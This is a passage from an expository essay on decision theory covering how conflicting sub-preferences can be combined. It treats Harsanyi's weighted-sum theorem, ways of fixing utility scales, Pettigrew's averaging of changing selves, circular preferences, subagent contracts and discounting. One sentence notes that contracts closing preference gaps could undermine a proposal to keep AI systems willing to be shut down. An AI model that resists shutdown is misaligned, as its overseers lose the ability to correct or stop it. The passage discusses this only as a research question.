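Many ordinary preferences don't look separable. Someone may like a glass of wine now and then but not every day, so the value of wine on Tuesday depends on whether she had some on Monday. According to the textbook, "wine on Tuesday" is then not one of her basic desires, or not the only one. If we also record whether she had wine the day before, a weighted sum may fit her preferences again. Adding detail to the options in this way also removed the circle in Maurice's preferences, and it carries the same risk here, that almost any preferences could be made to fit.

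Debreu's theorem is also limited to outcomes that are certain. Suppose an agent's utility is its number of loaves multiplied by its number of litres of oil. The logarithm of this product is a sum, log(loaves) + log(litres), and it ranks all bundles in the same order. But the two functions can rank gambles differently. Two loaves and two litres for certain have a product of 4 and a natural logarithm of about 1.39. An even chance of one of each or three of each has an average product of 5 and an average logarithm of about 1.10. If the agent maximises the average product, a sum describes its choices between bundles but not between gambles.

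### Harsanyi's theorem for one agent

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 gives conditions under which a sum works for lotteries too. He had groups of people in mind, but Silviu Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that the preferences may instead be "a single individual's competing interests". Read in this way, the theorem has four assumptions:

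1. Each sub-preference satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
2. The agent's overall preferences also satisfy the axioms.
3. The sub-preferences and the overall preferences all use the same probabilities.
4. If every sub-preference ranks two lotteries equally, the agent is indifferent between them. This is called *Pareto indifference*.

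It follows that there are fixed weights and a constant c for which

U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

The constant has no effect on choices. The weights are the same for every option.

The proof has three steps. The first shows that total utility depends only on the list of part utilities. Suppose lotteries X and Y have the same expected utility for every sub-preference. Then every sub-preference ranks them equally, so the agent is indifferent between them and U(X) = U(Y). So U = F(u₁, …, uₙ) for some function F.

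The second step uses a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. Let x and y be the lists of part utilities for X and Y. Because everything uses the same probabilities, the list for the new lottery is px + (1 − p)y. The agent also ranks this lottery by expected utility, so

F(px + (1 − p)y) = pF(x) + (1 − p)F(y).

In other words, the total for an average of two lists is the average of their totals.

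The third step shows that only a weighted sum behaves this way. We set the zero of every scale, including U, so that one outcome scores 0 on all of them. Mixing x with this outcome, with probability p on x, gives F(px) = pF(x). Mixing x and y in equal parts then gives F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y). If no lottery has the list x + y, we can first shrink both lists by the same factor. A function with these two properties is linear, so it multiplies each part utility by a fixed number and adds the results. Restoring the original zeros adds the constant c.

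An agent with two sub-preferences might have three options, with utilities (20, 0), (0, 20) and (10, 10). A fair coin toss between the first two has an expected utility of 10 on each sub-preference, the same as the third, so the agent must be indifferent between the coin toss and (10, 10). If it values (20, 0) and (0, 20) equally, it must value (10, 10) the same as either, even though (10, 10) is more balanced.

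Someone who maximizes a weighted sum of her utilities for warmth and light can still have good reason to divide her oil between the two. The sum is linear in those utilities, but it need not be linear in litres of oil, because each extra litre in the lamp may add less to the utility of light.

If she cares about balance itself, she isn't indifferent between the coin toss and (10, 10), even though the two options tie on warmth and on light, so she violates the fourth assumption. Critics of utilitarianism similarly argue that even if everyone is indifferent between two states of society, one may be worse because it involves gratuitous violations of rights. The objection is weaker for a single agent, because we can say that we left a sub-preference for balance off her list. But if we can add anything we like to the list, we could add her overall utility function and give it a weight of 1 and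 everything else a weight of 0, so the theorem is informative only if we have some independent way to tell what her sub-preferences are.

#### Positive weights

The assumptions so far allow a weight to be zero or negative. Pitis chose the weak fourth assumption partly so that a group can go against the preferences of a sociopath. A single agent might treat its own spite the same way, picking whichever option satisfies the spite least when its other sub-preferences tie.

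To rule this out, we need the stronger assumption that the agent prefers X to Y whenever at least one sub-preference ranks X above Y and none ranks Y above X. If X and Y tie on every sub-preference except the first, which ranks X higher, the difference in total utility is w₁ × (u₁(X) − u₁(Y)). The agent prefers X, so this product is positive, and since u₁(X) is greater than u₁(Y), w₁ is positive too. The same argument applies to the other weights, so we can divide them all by their total to make them add up to one, which turns the weighted sum into a weighted average.

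#### Why the probabilities must be the same

The third assumption is easy to overlook. Pettigrew describes Maura and Noni, who can stay at home or see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic of the president or a political drama. Staying at home is worth 0 to both.

| | Utility of biopic | Utility of drama | Confidence that it is a biopic | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maura | 3 | −5 | 75% | 1 |
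| Noni | −5 | 3 | 25% | 1 |
| Equal average of utilities | −1 | −1 | any | −1 |

Both want to go, but the average of their utilities is higher if they stay at home, whichever film it turns out to be. If staying at home were worth 1 to each of them, both would be indifferent, but the average would still be higher at home.

Attributes and drives don't raise this problem, because the agent uses one set of beliefs for all of them. Selves do, since Erik at ninety may disagree with his younger self about what is likely as well as about what is enjoyable. Pettigrew uses the present self's beliefs throughout. He argues that these beliefs, if rational, already take account of what the person expects to learn. This makes the sum possible, but the fourth assumption now applies to what Erik at ninety would prefer if he still had his younger self's beliefs, which may differ from what he will actually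 prefer.

### What a weight means

The theorem shows that the weights exist, but their size depends on the scales of the utility functions. Suppose an agent chooses among three options and has two sub-preferences, each with a weight of 0.5. The last two columns show what happens if we multiply the second utility function by ten and keep the weights the same.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Total | u₂ × 10 | New total |
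|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 6 | 3.3 |

The agent chooses C, the compromise, with the original numbers and B with the larger ones, even though both sets of numbers represent the same sub-preference. To get the original choice back, we would have to cut the second weight from 0.5 to 0.05, so "equal weights" has no meaning until we have fixed the scales.

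Once the scales are fixed, we can infer limits on the weights from the agent's choices. With the original numbers and weights of w and 1 − w, option A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.6 whatever w is. So if the agent chooses C and is not indifferent, w must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. For an agent whose preferences are already settled, we can use any scale, because we can choose the weights to fit its behaviour. The scales matter when someone still has to set the weights, such as a person who wants to give two of her concerns equal importance, or the designer of Pitis's household robot, which has to serve both Alice and her husband Bob.

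### Ways to fix the scales

The simplest method is *equal range*, also known as the zero-one rule. It scales every utility function so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. The numbers for A, B and C already have this form, so under this rule it makes sense to say the two sub-preferences have equal weight.

But the extremes depend on which outcomes we consider. Pettigrew (2018), in a later draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a man called Michael who keeps imagining more horrifying scenarios. Each new scenario gets the score of 0, which raises the scores of everything else, including his utility for a lemon ice cream. Yet it is hard to believe that he values the ice cream more than before.

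Another method, *equal variance*, divides each utility function by its standard deviation across the outcomes. In a long list, one extreme outcome usually affects the standard deviation less than the range, but the result still depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose we add a terrible option D, with utilities of −9 and 0, to the three above. The table gives the totals for equal weights before and after adding D.

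| Method | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range, without D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | C |
| Equal range, with D | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.78 | B |
| Equal variance, without D | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.46 | C |
| Equal variance, with D | 0.12 | 1.18 | 0.78 | B |

Under both methods, including D changes the choice from C to B, though nobody would ever pick D. D stretches the first scale, so the differences between A, B and C look small on it. Under equal variance, even listing the same outcome twice can change the result.

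Harsanyi proposed *empathetic comparison*, which doesn't depend on extremes. Suppose Aneri knows her friends Ben and Camille well. She can ask whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, and which gambles between such positions she would accept. If she gets this right, her answers put both friends' utilities on a single scale. The same method might work for her own future selves, whom she presumably knows better than her friends. But Pettigrew doubts that it works where we need it most. He wonders whether he could accurately compare losing his job now with how his child losing theirs would seem to the parent he might become. L. A. Paul argues that we can't make such comparisons for experiences that transform us.

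Empathy doesn't seem to help us compare attributes, because an attribute such as the size of a flat has no experiences for us to imagine. Instead, we have to ask the agent how much extra rent she would pay for ten more square metres. Her answer gives the exchange rate between floor area and rent, so we don't need a separate rule for fixing the scales.

### Averaging past, present and future selves

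Pettigrew's main proposal is that a person whose values change should maximize a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves, using her present beliefs. His leading example is Aneri's choice between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She would now find police work too restrictive. But people tend to absorb the values of their profession, so if she joins the police she will come to value conformity more.

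In Pettigrew's example, a woman choosing a career currently assigns a utility of 3 to police work and 5 to conservation work. If she joins the police, her future self will assign police work 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self 1 − α. Then police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation work scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7. She can therefore give her present values more than twice the weight of her future ones and still have reason to choose the career she now values less.

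Her case also shows that fixing the unit of each scale is not always enough. If we subtract 4 from every utility of the future police officer, her 10 becomes 6, but the differences between her utilities stay the same. With equal weights, this lowers the score of police work from 6.5 to 4.5, which puts it below conservation at 5. In most sums such a shift is harmless because it affects every option equally. Here it affects only police work, since the future police officer exists only if Aneri joins the police.

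Pettigrew suggests fixing both the unit and the zero by *matching intervals*. As a police officer, Aneri might judge that one outcome has risen in her estimation by exactly as much as she used to prefer it to another. Two such judgements are enough to put both selves on the same scale. He thinks this is reasonable to ask of people. However, Aneri has to choose before she becomes a police officer, so she needs to predict these judgements, and his doubts about empathy seem to apply to her predictions too.

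#### Why an average

Pettigrew's argument for averaging starts from the idea that a compromise should not be further from anyone's view than it has to be. He calls this the principle of *minimal mutilation*. Omar, Pepijn and Quentin assign these utilities to a trip to the cinema and a game of darts:

| | Omar | Pepijn | Quentin | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
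| Darts | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The second proposal is closer to all three friends than the first is. If we plot each friend's utilities as a point on a graph, the three points form a triangle, and the points inside it and on its edges are exactly the weighted averages of the friends' utilities. For any point outside the triangle, some point in the triangle is closer to all three corners, but for a point already in the triangle, no other point is closer to all three.

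This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. Pettigrew defends this measure with five conditions that he thinks any measure of disagreement should satisfy. One is that adding a topic on which two people agree completely doesn't change the distance between them. The argument also assumes a common scale, because without one the points have no definite positions on the graph. It supports averaging, but it treats every point in the triangle alike, including the corners, where one person gets their way entirely, so it gives Aneri no reason to give her future self's preferences any weight.

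#### Objections

Susanne Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, raises the related objection that the theory puts no rational limits on the weights except that they add up to one. In her example, Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his payments to charity after he retires, and he can't reverse his decision. He likes the idea now but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Either choice maximizes some weighted average, so the theory gives him no guidance.

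Pettigrew accepts that there are few absolute limits on the weights, but thinks that some weights are more reasonable than others. We should give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to us, for example by sharing more memories and values with us. We should also give some weight to past selves whose sacrifices we benefit from. This favours Fernando's present self, and so the donation. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should buy the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. We could add a rule that morally better values get more weight, but there would be equally good reason to add rules for many other considerations. Burri concludes that the theory offers only some useful pointers, though she doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

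That criticism seems right if the theory is meant as a guide. It is a weaker objection to the weighted average as a description of someone who has already made up her mind, since her choices then show roughly what weights she uses.

A second objection, from Matthias Hild, is that the result can depend on how finely we describe the options. If Maura and Noni consider only the outcome "we see *Washington*", each gives it a utility of 1, so the average is 1 and they should go. If they distinguish the biopic from the drama, the average utility of each option is −1 and they should stay at home. Pettigrew shows that his own rule has the same defect, and replies that we should use a description detailed enough to include everything that any of the selves ever cares about. This gives a definite answer, but it requires Aneri to know today everything that might matter to her in thirty years.

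### Acting on one preference at random

An agent that maximizes a weighted sum takes all its sub-preferences into account in every choice, so a weight of 0.3 does not mean that a sub-preference determines 30% of the agent's choices. That would be true of an agent that picked one sub-preference at random, with probability equal to its weight, and acted on it alone. The two procedures lead to different choices.

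In the earlier example with options A, B and C, using the original scales and equal weights, the random agent chooses A or B with equal probability. It never chooses C, because C isn't the favourite of either sub-preference. Yet on each utility function, C is worth 0.6 and the coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 0.5. Both sub-preferences therefore rank C above the coin toss, even though the coin toss was meant to satisfy each of them some of the time.

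With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the random agent chooses A 70% of the time. The maximizer always chooses A, because A scores 0.7, C scores 0.6 and B scores 0.3. In general, the random agent's expected score is an average of the scores of the options it might choose, so it can never exceed the best option's score.

The random procedure does have the advantage of needing no common scale. If we multiply the second utility function by ten, B still has the highest utility under that function, and the agent still chooses B with the same probability. The random procedure may also describe some real agents better. The study that treated a language model's repeated answers as a mixture of several hidden rankings described them with a similar procedure.

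### Values that resist a common scale

Some philosophers would reject the search for a common scale. Perhaps no exact amount of money is worth as much as a wedding album, and no number of pleasant evenings equals a monk's devotion. Pettigrew points out that we compare strengths of desire all the time, as when someone says they value a walk in the woods much more than being stuck in traffic. But we can make such rough comparisons without an exact exchange rate.

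On a modest version of the objection, the weights are merely imprecise. Suppose an agent regards every w from 0.3 to 0.7 as acceptable, and prefers one option to another only if the first scores higher at all of these weights. It then has no preference between A and B, because A scores higher when w is above 0.5 and B scores higher when w is below 0.5. If A is improved slightly, from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the agent prefers the improved A to the original but still has no preference between the improved A and B, since at a weight of 0.3 B scores 0.7 and the improved A scores 0.33. Thornley found the same pattern in the choice between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

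Such an agent's preferences are incomplete, so Harsanyi's second assumption fails and no single weighted sum represents them. A range of weighted sums still does, and much of the mathematics and many of the verdicts carry over. For example, the agent still prefers (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5), because the first has a higher weighted sum under every weighting in the range.

In a stronger version, there is no exchange rate at all, not even a rough one. For example, someone might refuse to betray a friend for any amount of money. Vetoes like this are harder to fit into a sum than imprecise rates are, and so are circular preferences and sub-preferences that discount the future at different rates.

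Someone who takes the album today may take the egg tomorrow without having changed her mind about either. If she had exact weights and was not indifferent, she would have to choose the same way both times. So a defender of exact weights can't simply argue that an agent has to choose something and that its choice shows which option it prefers.

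## Conflicting preferences that fixed weights cannot represent

A flat-hunter who can't say how much rent a shorter commute is worth might instead choose whichever of two flats is better on more attributes. But if she compares several flats in pairs this way, she can end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no weighted sum of the attributes can represent those preferences.

### Majority rule among attributes

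In 1954, Kenneth May gave 62 college students hypothetical choices between three marriage partners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), reproduce his descriptions:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

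Candidate A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Seventeen students preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, and none chose the reverse cycle. The other 45 gave consistent rankings, and 21 of them ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent.

May thought the 17 students were counting attributes. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences "even to an approximation". That claim is stronger than his experiment supports, since nearly three quarters of the students had a ranking that a utility function could represent.

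Majority rule ignores the size of the difference on each attribute. If attributes are scored from 1 to 3, A gets 3 for intelligence, 1 for looks and 2 for wealth, while B gets 2, 3 and 1. A is one point ahead on intelligence and on wealth, but two points behind on looks, so the two tie under equal weights. Majority rule counts the two-point deficit as a single loss, so A wins by two attributes to one.

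Other rules that distort the size of differences can produce circular preferences. Suppose an employer prefers the more intelligent candidate, but treats IQ scores less than three points apart as equal and then goes by experience. The first candidate has an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience, the second has 117 and three years, and the third has 119 and none. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third for their experience, but prefers the third to the first for intelligence. Amos Tversky selected people who seemed to use a rule like this and correctly predicted that their choices between gambles would be circular.

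Choices can form a cycle even if each one requires a near-unanimous majority of attributes. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example with twelve options, in which someone chooses one option over another only if it is better on at least eleven of twelve attributes. They defend majority rule for people who know only how the options rank on each attribute and find it hard to trade attributes off. Such people lack the information needed for a weighted sum.

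#### How common circles are

It is hard to tell from repeated choices whether someone's preferences are circular. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the hypothetical example of an academic who meets a student three times a week. She always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. As a result, she chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, and she chooses the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre just as often. Taken together, these choices look circular, although her preferences on any one day form a ranking.

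If someone's choices come from a mixture of rankings like this, their frequencies must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The academic's frequencies give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. A colleague who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time, fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, although his choices look more orderly. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and many other data sets, and found no more failures than chance would produce.

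Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, objects that the test can miss circular preferences. A person would pass even if their preferences ran in one circle a third of the time, ran in the opposite circle another third, and formed a ranking the rest of the time. He instead asked each question twice within a session, so that a changed answer could be treated as an error, and repeated this over 30 sessions. Seven of his 22 participants showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least some of the time.

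Birnbaum used gambles designed to produce circles, which Butler and Pogrebna (2018) had given to 100 students in *Predictably intransitive preferences*. In one set, X pays £15 with a probability of two thirds and £3 otherwise, Y pays £10 for certain, and Z pays £27 with a probability of one third and £5 otherwise. X has a two-thirds chance of paying more than Y, Y has the same chance of paying more than Z, and Z has a five-ninths chance of paying more than X. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Each time the students saw this set, about 60% chose in a circle, and 26% chose in the same circle both times. The rates for the other ten sets were much lower, between 4% and 35%. The most common circle in this set ran in the opposite direction to the one that rule produces, so the rule can't explain most of the result.

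Wang, He and He (2021) studied May's subject, the choice between potential partners, in *Transitive mate preferences*. They found that people rarely made circular choices, and that rankings explained most participants' choices better than circular preferences did. So real circular preferences do seem to occur, but mostly among options that someone has selected to elicit them.

Counting can also give two answers to the same question. Nurmi's *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* describes someone who has three advisers to help fill a university post. Each adviser names the better of two applicants in each of three areas.

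| | Research | Teaching | Funding | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | A | B | A | A |
| Adviser 2 | A | A | B | A |
| Adviser 3 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority | A | B | B | |

Most advisers favour A overall, but B is ahead in most areas. Nurmi concludes that the person may reasonably have no preference between the applicants. An equal-weighted sum of the nine judgements favours B by five to four, but only because it treats every judgement as equally strong.

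### Committees with vetoes

An agent might instead refuse any change that is worse by even one of its sub-preferences. John Wentworth once used such agents to argue that an agent can avoid waste without having a utility function. His example was an agent that keeps pepperoni pizza if it has pepperoni and mushroom if it has mushroom, like a committee of two people who prefer different toppings and must both agree to any swap. Each swap the committee accepts makes at least one member better off and none worse off, so no series of swaps can lead back to the start. Wentworth concluded that any unexploitable agent with incomplete preferences could be described as such a committee.

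Nate Soares later persuaded him that this overlooked contracts. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David share a pizza, and from time to time someone offers to replace it with another. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes switching to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes switching to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree in advance to give up these two vetoes, which would make their joint ranking complete, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. A weighted sum gives the same ranking if David's weight is between one third and two thirds.

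Whether both gain from this contract depends on how likely each offer is. Suppose that without the contract they would end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. In 10% of all cases, they would have mushroom and turn down a final offer of anchovy, and in another 40%, they would have anchovy and turn down a final offer of pepperoni.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
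|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both give up the veto | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| John gives it up, David does so with probability 1/4 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

David would reject the simple contract because he would lose anchovy too often. The randomized contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and shifts some of the chance of mushroom to pepperoni, so both of them gain.

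Wentworth and Lorell argue that this trick works whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between either of them and some C. If no three outcomes fit this pattern, a utility function already represents the agent's choices between outcomes. So an agent that can bind itself has a reason to keep signing contracts until a utility function represents its choices. If they are right, designers can't assume that gaps in an AI's preferences will last, which matters for Thornley's proposal to use such gaps to keep AI systems willing to be shut down.

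They present this as an informal argument and point out several weaknesses. If the members disagree on how likely each offer is, they may not find probabilities that suit them both. The members also ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they sign the contract. Bargaining can also break down, because there are usually many contracts that benefit both sides.

The argument also assumes that a veto can be traded. Someone who won't betray a friend for any amount of money may also refuse a contract that makes one betrayal more likely in order to make another less likely. If she objects to *committing* a betrayal, rather than wanting to minimize the number of betrayals, she gains nothing she wants from the contract.

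### Parts that withhold judgement

Each member of Wentworth's committee knows what he wants, but a sub-preference can itself be undecided, as when someone wants meaningful work but isn't sure whether the army or the church would provide more of it. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) represents an undecided sub-preference by a set of utility functions. The sub-preference ranks one option at least as high as another only if every function in the set does.

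Kurata and Nakamura study groups, but the same mathematics applies to one agent. Suppose her concern for money favours the army, while her concern for meaning leaves the army and the church unranked. The ordinary Pareto principle doesn't apply, because only one of her concerns favours the army. But neither concern ranks the church at least as high as the army. Kurata and Nakamura propose that the overall preference should respect this kind of agreement too, so hers shouldn't rank the church at least as high either.

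They prove that this principle has a precise consequence, provided that some outcome is better than another on every function. If we take one utility function from each party's set, in any combination, some weighted sum of them must be among the overall utility functions. Suppose the army scores 1 for money and the church 0. For meaning, one function gives the army 1 and the church 0, and another gives the reverse. If money has a weight of 0.3, the two sums are:

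| Function for meaning | Army | Church |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the army | 1 | 0 |
| Favours the church | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The sums disagree, so she has no overall preference. The new principle prevents her from dropping the first sum and declaring the church better. The ordinary Pareto principle alone would let her drop either sum. The theorem also allows the weights to differ from one combination to another, so an agent can satisfy it without a single set of weights.

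### Compromises and coin tosses

An agent can also have complete preferences that no weighted sum represents. Suppose its three options are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) to two sub-preferences. With weights w and 1 − w, the first two options score w and 1 − w, and the third scores 0.4. One of the first two always scores at least 0.5, so the third never scores highest. Yet an agent might well choose the third, because each of the others gives one sub-preference nothing.

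A rule that multiplies the utilities chooses the compromise, because the compromise scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the extremes score 1 × 0 = 0. John Nash proposed a rule of this kind for bargaining in 1950. The utilities don't need a common unit, because multiplying one utility function by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the order the same. But they need a fixed zero. If we add 1 to every utility, the compromise loses, because it scores 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 and the extremes score 2 × 1 = 2. In bargaining, the zero is what each side gets if the talks fail, but it is less clear what the zero should be for a person's wish for warmth or light.

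The case changes if the agent can toss a coin between the two extremes. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 on each sub-preference, so both rank it above the compromise. There are two ways to apply the product rule to it:

- **Multiply, then average.** Each result of the toss has a product of 0, so the toss scores 0. The agent keeps the compromise, although both sub-preferences favour the toss.
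- **Average, then multiply.** The toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent prefers it to the compromise. But once the coin has landed, the agent has an option that scores 0 and would rather have the compromise.

In the second case, the agent would pay a penny to swap the compromise for the toss and another penny to swap the result for the compromise, and it could repeat this until it ran out of pennies. To avoid the loss, it would have to stick to the result of the toss, so its choices would depend on its history. Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that no preferences satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms could produce the choices that Nash's rule makes.

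So the example is much less of a problem for weighted sums when the agent can randomize. If no weighting would choose a compromise, then both sub-preferences would prefer some lottery to it. Equal weights do choose the earlier compromise, (0.6, 0.6), and no lottery is better for both sub-preferences. The product rule still differs from a weighted sum if the agent can't randomize, or if it cares whether the actual result is balanced and not only the expected one.

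Coin tosses cause trouble for majority rule as well. *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* gives examples in which a majority ranks the original options without a circle, but a circle appears once lotteries between them are allowed. Here is a simple case with three sub-preferences:

| Sub-preference | A | B | C | Coin toss between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
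| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Without the coin toss, B beats A and C by two to one, and A beats C. Adding the coin toss creates a cycle in which A beats the coin toss, the coin toss beats B, and B beats A.

### Weights that depend on the options

Some choices seem to depend on what else is available. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest at dinner leaves the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two. As with Maurice, we could describe her outcomes more finely, so that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two. A sub-preference for politeness could then have a fixed weight. Alternatively, we could let the weights depend on the options.

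Peitler and Schlag give conditions under which an agent must apply the equal-range method separately to each list of options and then add up the rescaled utilities. The agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms within any one list, but its weights can change from one list to the next.

Under this method, adding the terrible option (−9, 0) can change the agent's choice, although the agent would never pick it. Peitler and Schlag rule out this effect for any option that each sub-preference ranks level with some lottery over the rest of the list. The terrible option can still affect the choice because the first sub-preference ranks it below everything else available.

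Peitler and Schlag see this sensitivity as a way to account for context. That is reasonable if the agent can learn something about what is at stake from the list. But someone who controls the list could steer the agent's choice by adding options that nobody wants. Their other rule avoids this by scaling each function over every option that could be on a list, which keeps the weights fixed. The agent then has to know all of these options in advance.

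### Sub-preferences with different discount rates

Fixed weights can also fail to represent preferences about rewards that arrive at different times. Many models of choice *discount* future rewards, multiplying their value by a fixed factor for each period of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 after one period and 8.1 after two.

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to a patient sub-preference with a factor of 0.9 and an impatient one with a factor of 0.5. A reward of x after t periods is worth

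x × (0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ) / 2.

| Reward | Value today |
|---|---|
| 10 now | 10.00 |
| 12 in period 1 | 8.40 |
| 10 in period 10 | 1.75 |
| 12 in period 11 | 1.89 |

The agent takes 10 now over 12 one period later, but prefers 12 in period 11 to 10 in period 10. Rewards ten periods away have almost no weight in the impatient sub-preference, so the patient one almost entirely determines the choice. With these rewards, the agent is willing to wait for the 12 when the 10 is at least three periods away.

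This is consistent unless the agent goes back to equal weights when period 10 arrives. It then takes 10 immediately over 12 one period later, against its earlier plan. This reversal happens only if the later reward is between about 11.1 and 14.3. Even the patient sub-preference would never wait for a smaller reward, and the equal-weighted agent would wait for a larger one even when the 10 was available immediately. If both sub-preferences had the same discount factor, no reward would produce a reversal.

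Pitis shows how harmful such reversals can be. In his example, an agent can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

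The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent uses the same weights tomorrow, it will reach the same conclusion. It then puts off work every day and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that an agent can't generally avoid this while keeping its weights fixed. Today, the agent gives sub-preference i's value tomorrow a weight of wᵢγᵢ, where γᵢ is that sub-preference's discount factor. Tomorrow, with the same fixed weights, it gives that value a weight of wᵢ. The two rankings of tomorrow's options will always agree only if the two sets of weights differ only by a common factor γ, so that w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ. If neither weight is zero, both discount factors must equal γ, so they must be the same.

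The solution is to multiply each sub-preference's weight by its discount factor after every period, so the agent only has to remember one number for each sub-preference. After a day of play, the weights in Pitis's example become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working every day from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day and then working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. In the example with two rewards, the patient sub-preference has about 357 times the weight of the impatient one by period 10, and the agent waits for the reward of 12.

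In a sense, these shifting weights are still fixed, because the agent uses a single weighted sum to choose a whole plan on the first day, and the later weights are those it needs to carry out that plan. The error was to apply the first day's weights again each morning without taking into account what had already happened.

But sticking to the plan means the first day's preferences override all later ones. Pitis thinks this is a bad way to make long-term policy, because preferences change and nobody should be bound forever by their ancestors' wishes. As a compromise, he suggests that the agent mix the carried-over weights with fresh ones, giving the old weights a share η. He tests this on an agent that gradually comes to value occasional play.

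| Share of old weights (η) | What the agent does | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the first day's preferences lose almost nothing, and the later ones eventually get their way.

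Peitler and Schlag's rule gives later selves more influence from the start. Suppose a person has one unit to consume over two periods. Her present self values consumption in the second period half as much as in the first, and her future self doesn't care about the past. If c₁ and c₂ are the amounts consumed and utility is proportional to them, the present self's utility is c₁ + 0.5c₂ and the future self's is c₂. Both utilities already range from 0 to 1, so the rule adds them without rescaling. The total is c₁ + 1.5c₂, so she should save everything for the second period. This happens because the present self gets utility from anticipating later consumption, but the future self gets none from remembering earlier consumption. Peitler and Schlag leave open whether people are this indifferent to their past.

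### Evidence from human choices

People sometimes pay to limit their own future choices, for example by locking money away in an account. An agent that expected to follow its present plan would have no reason to do this. In 1981, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin explained such behaviour by dividing a person into a farsighted *planner* and a series of *doers* who each care only about the present. The planner can use willpower to restrain the doers or adopt rules that leave them less to decide.

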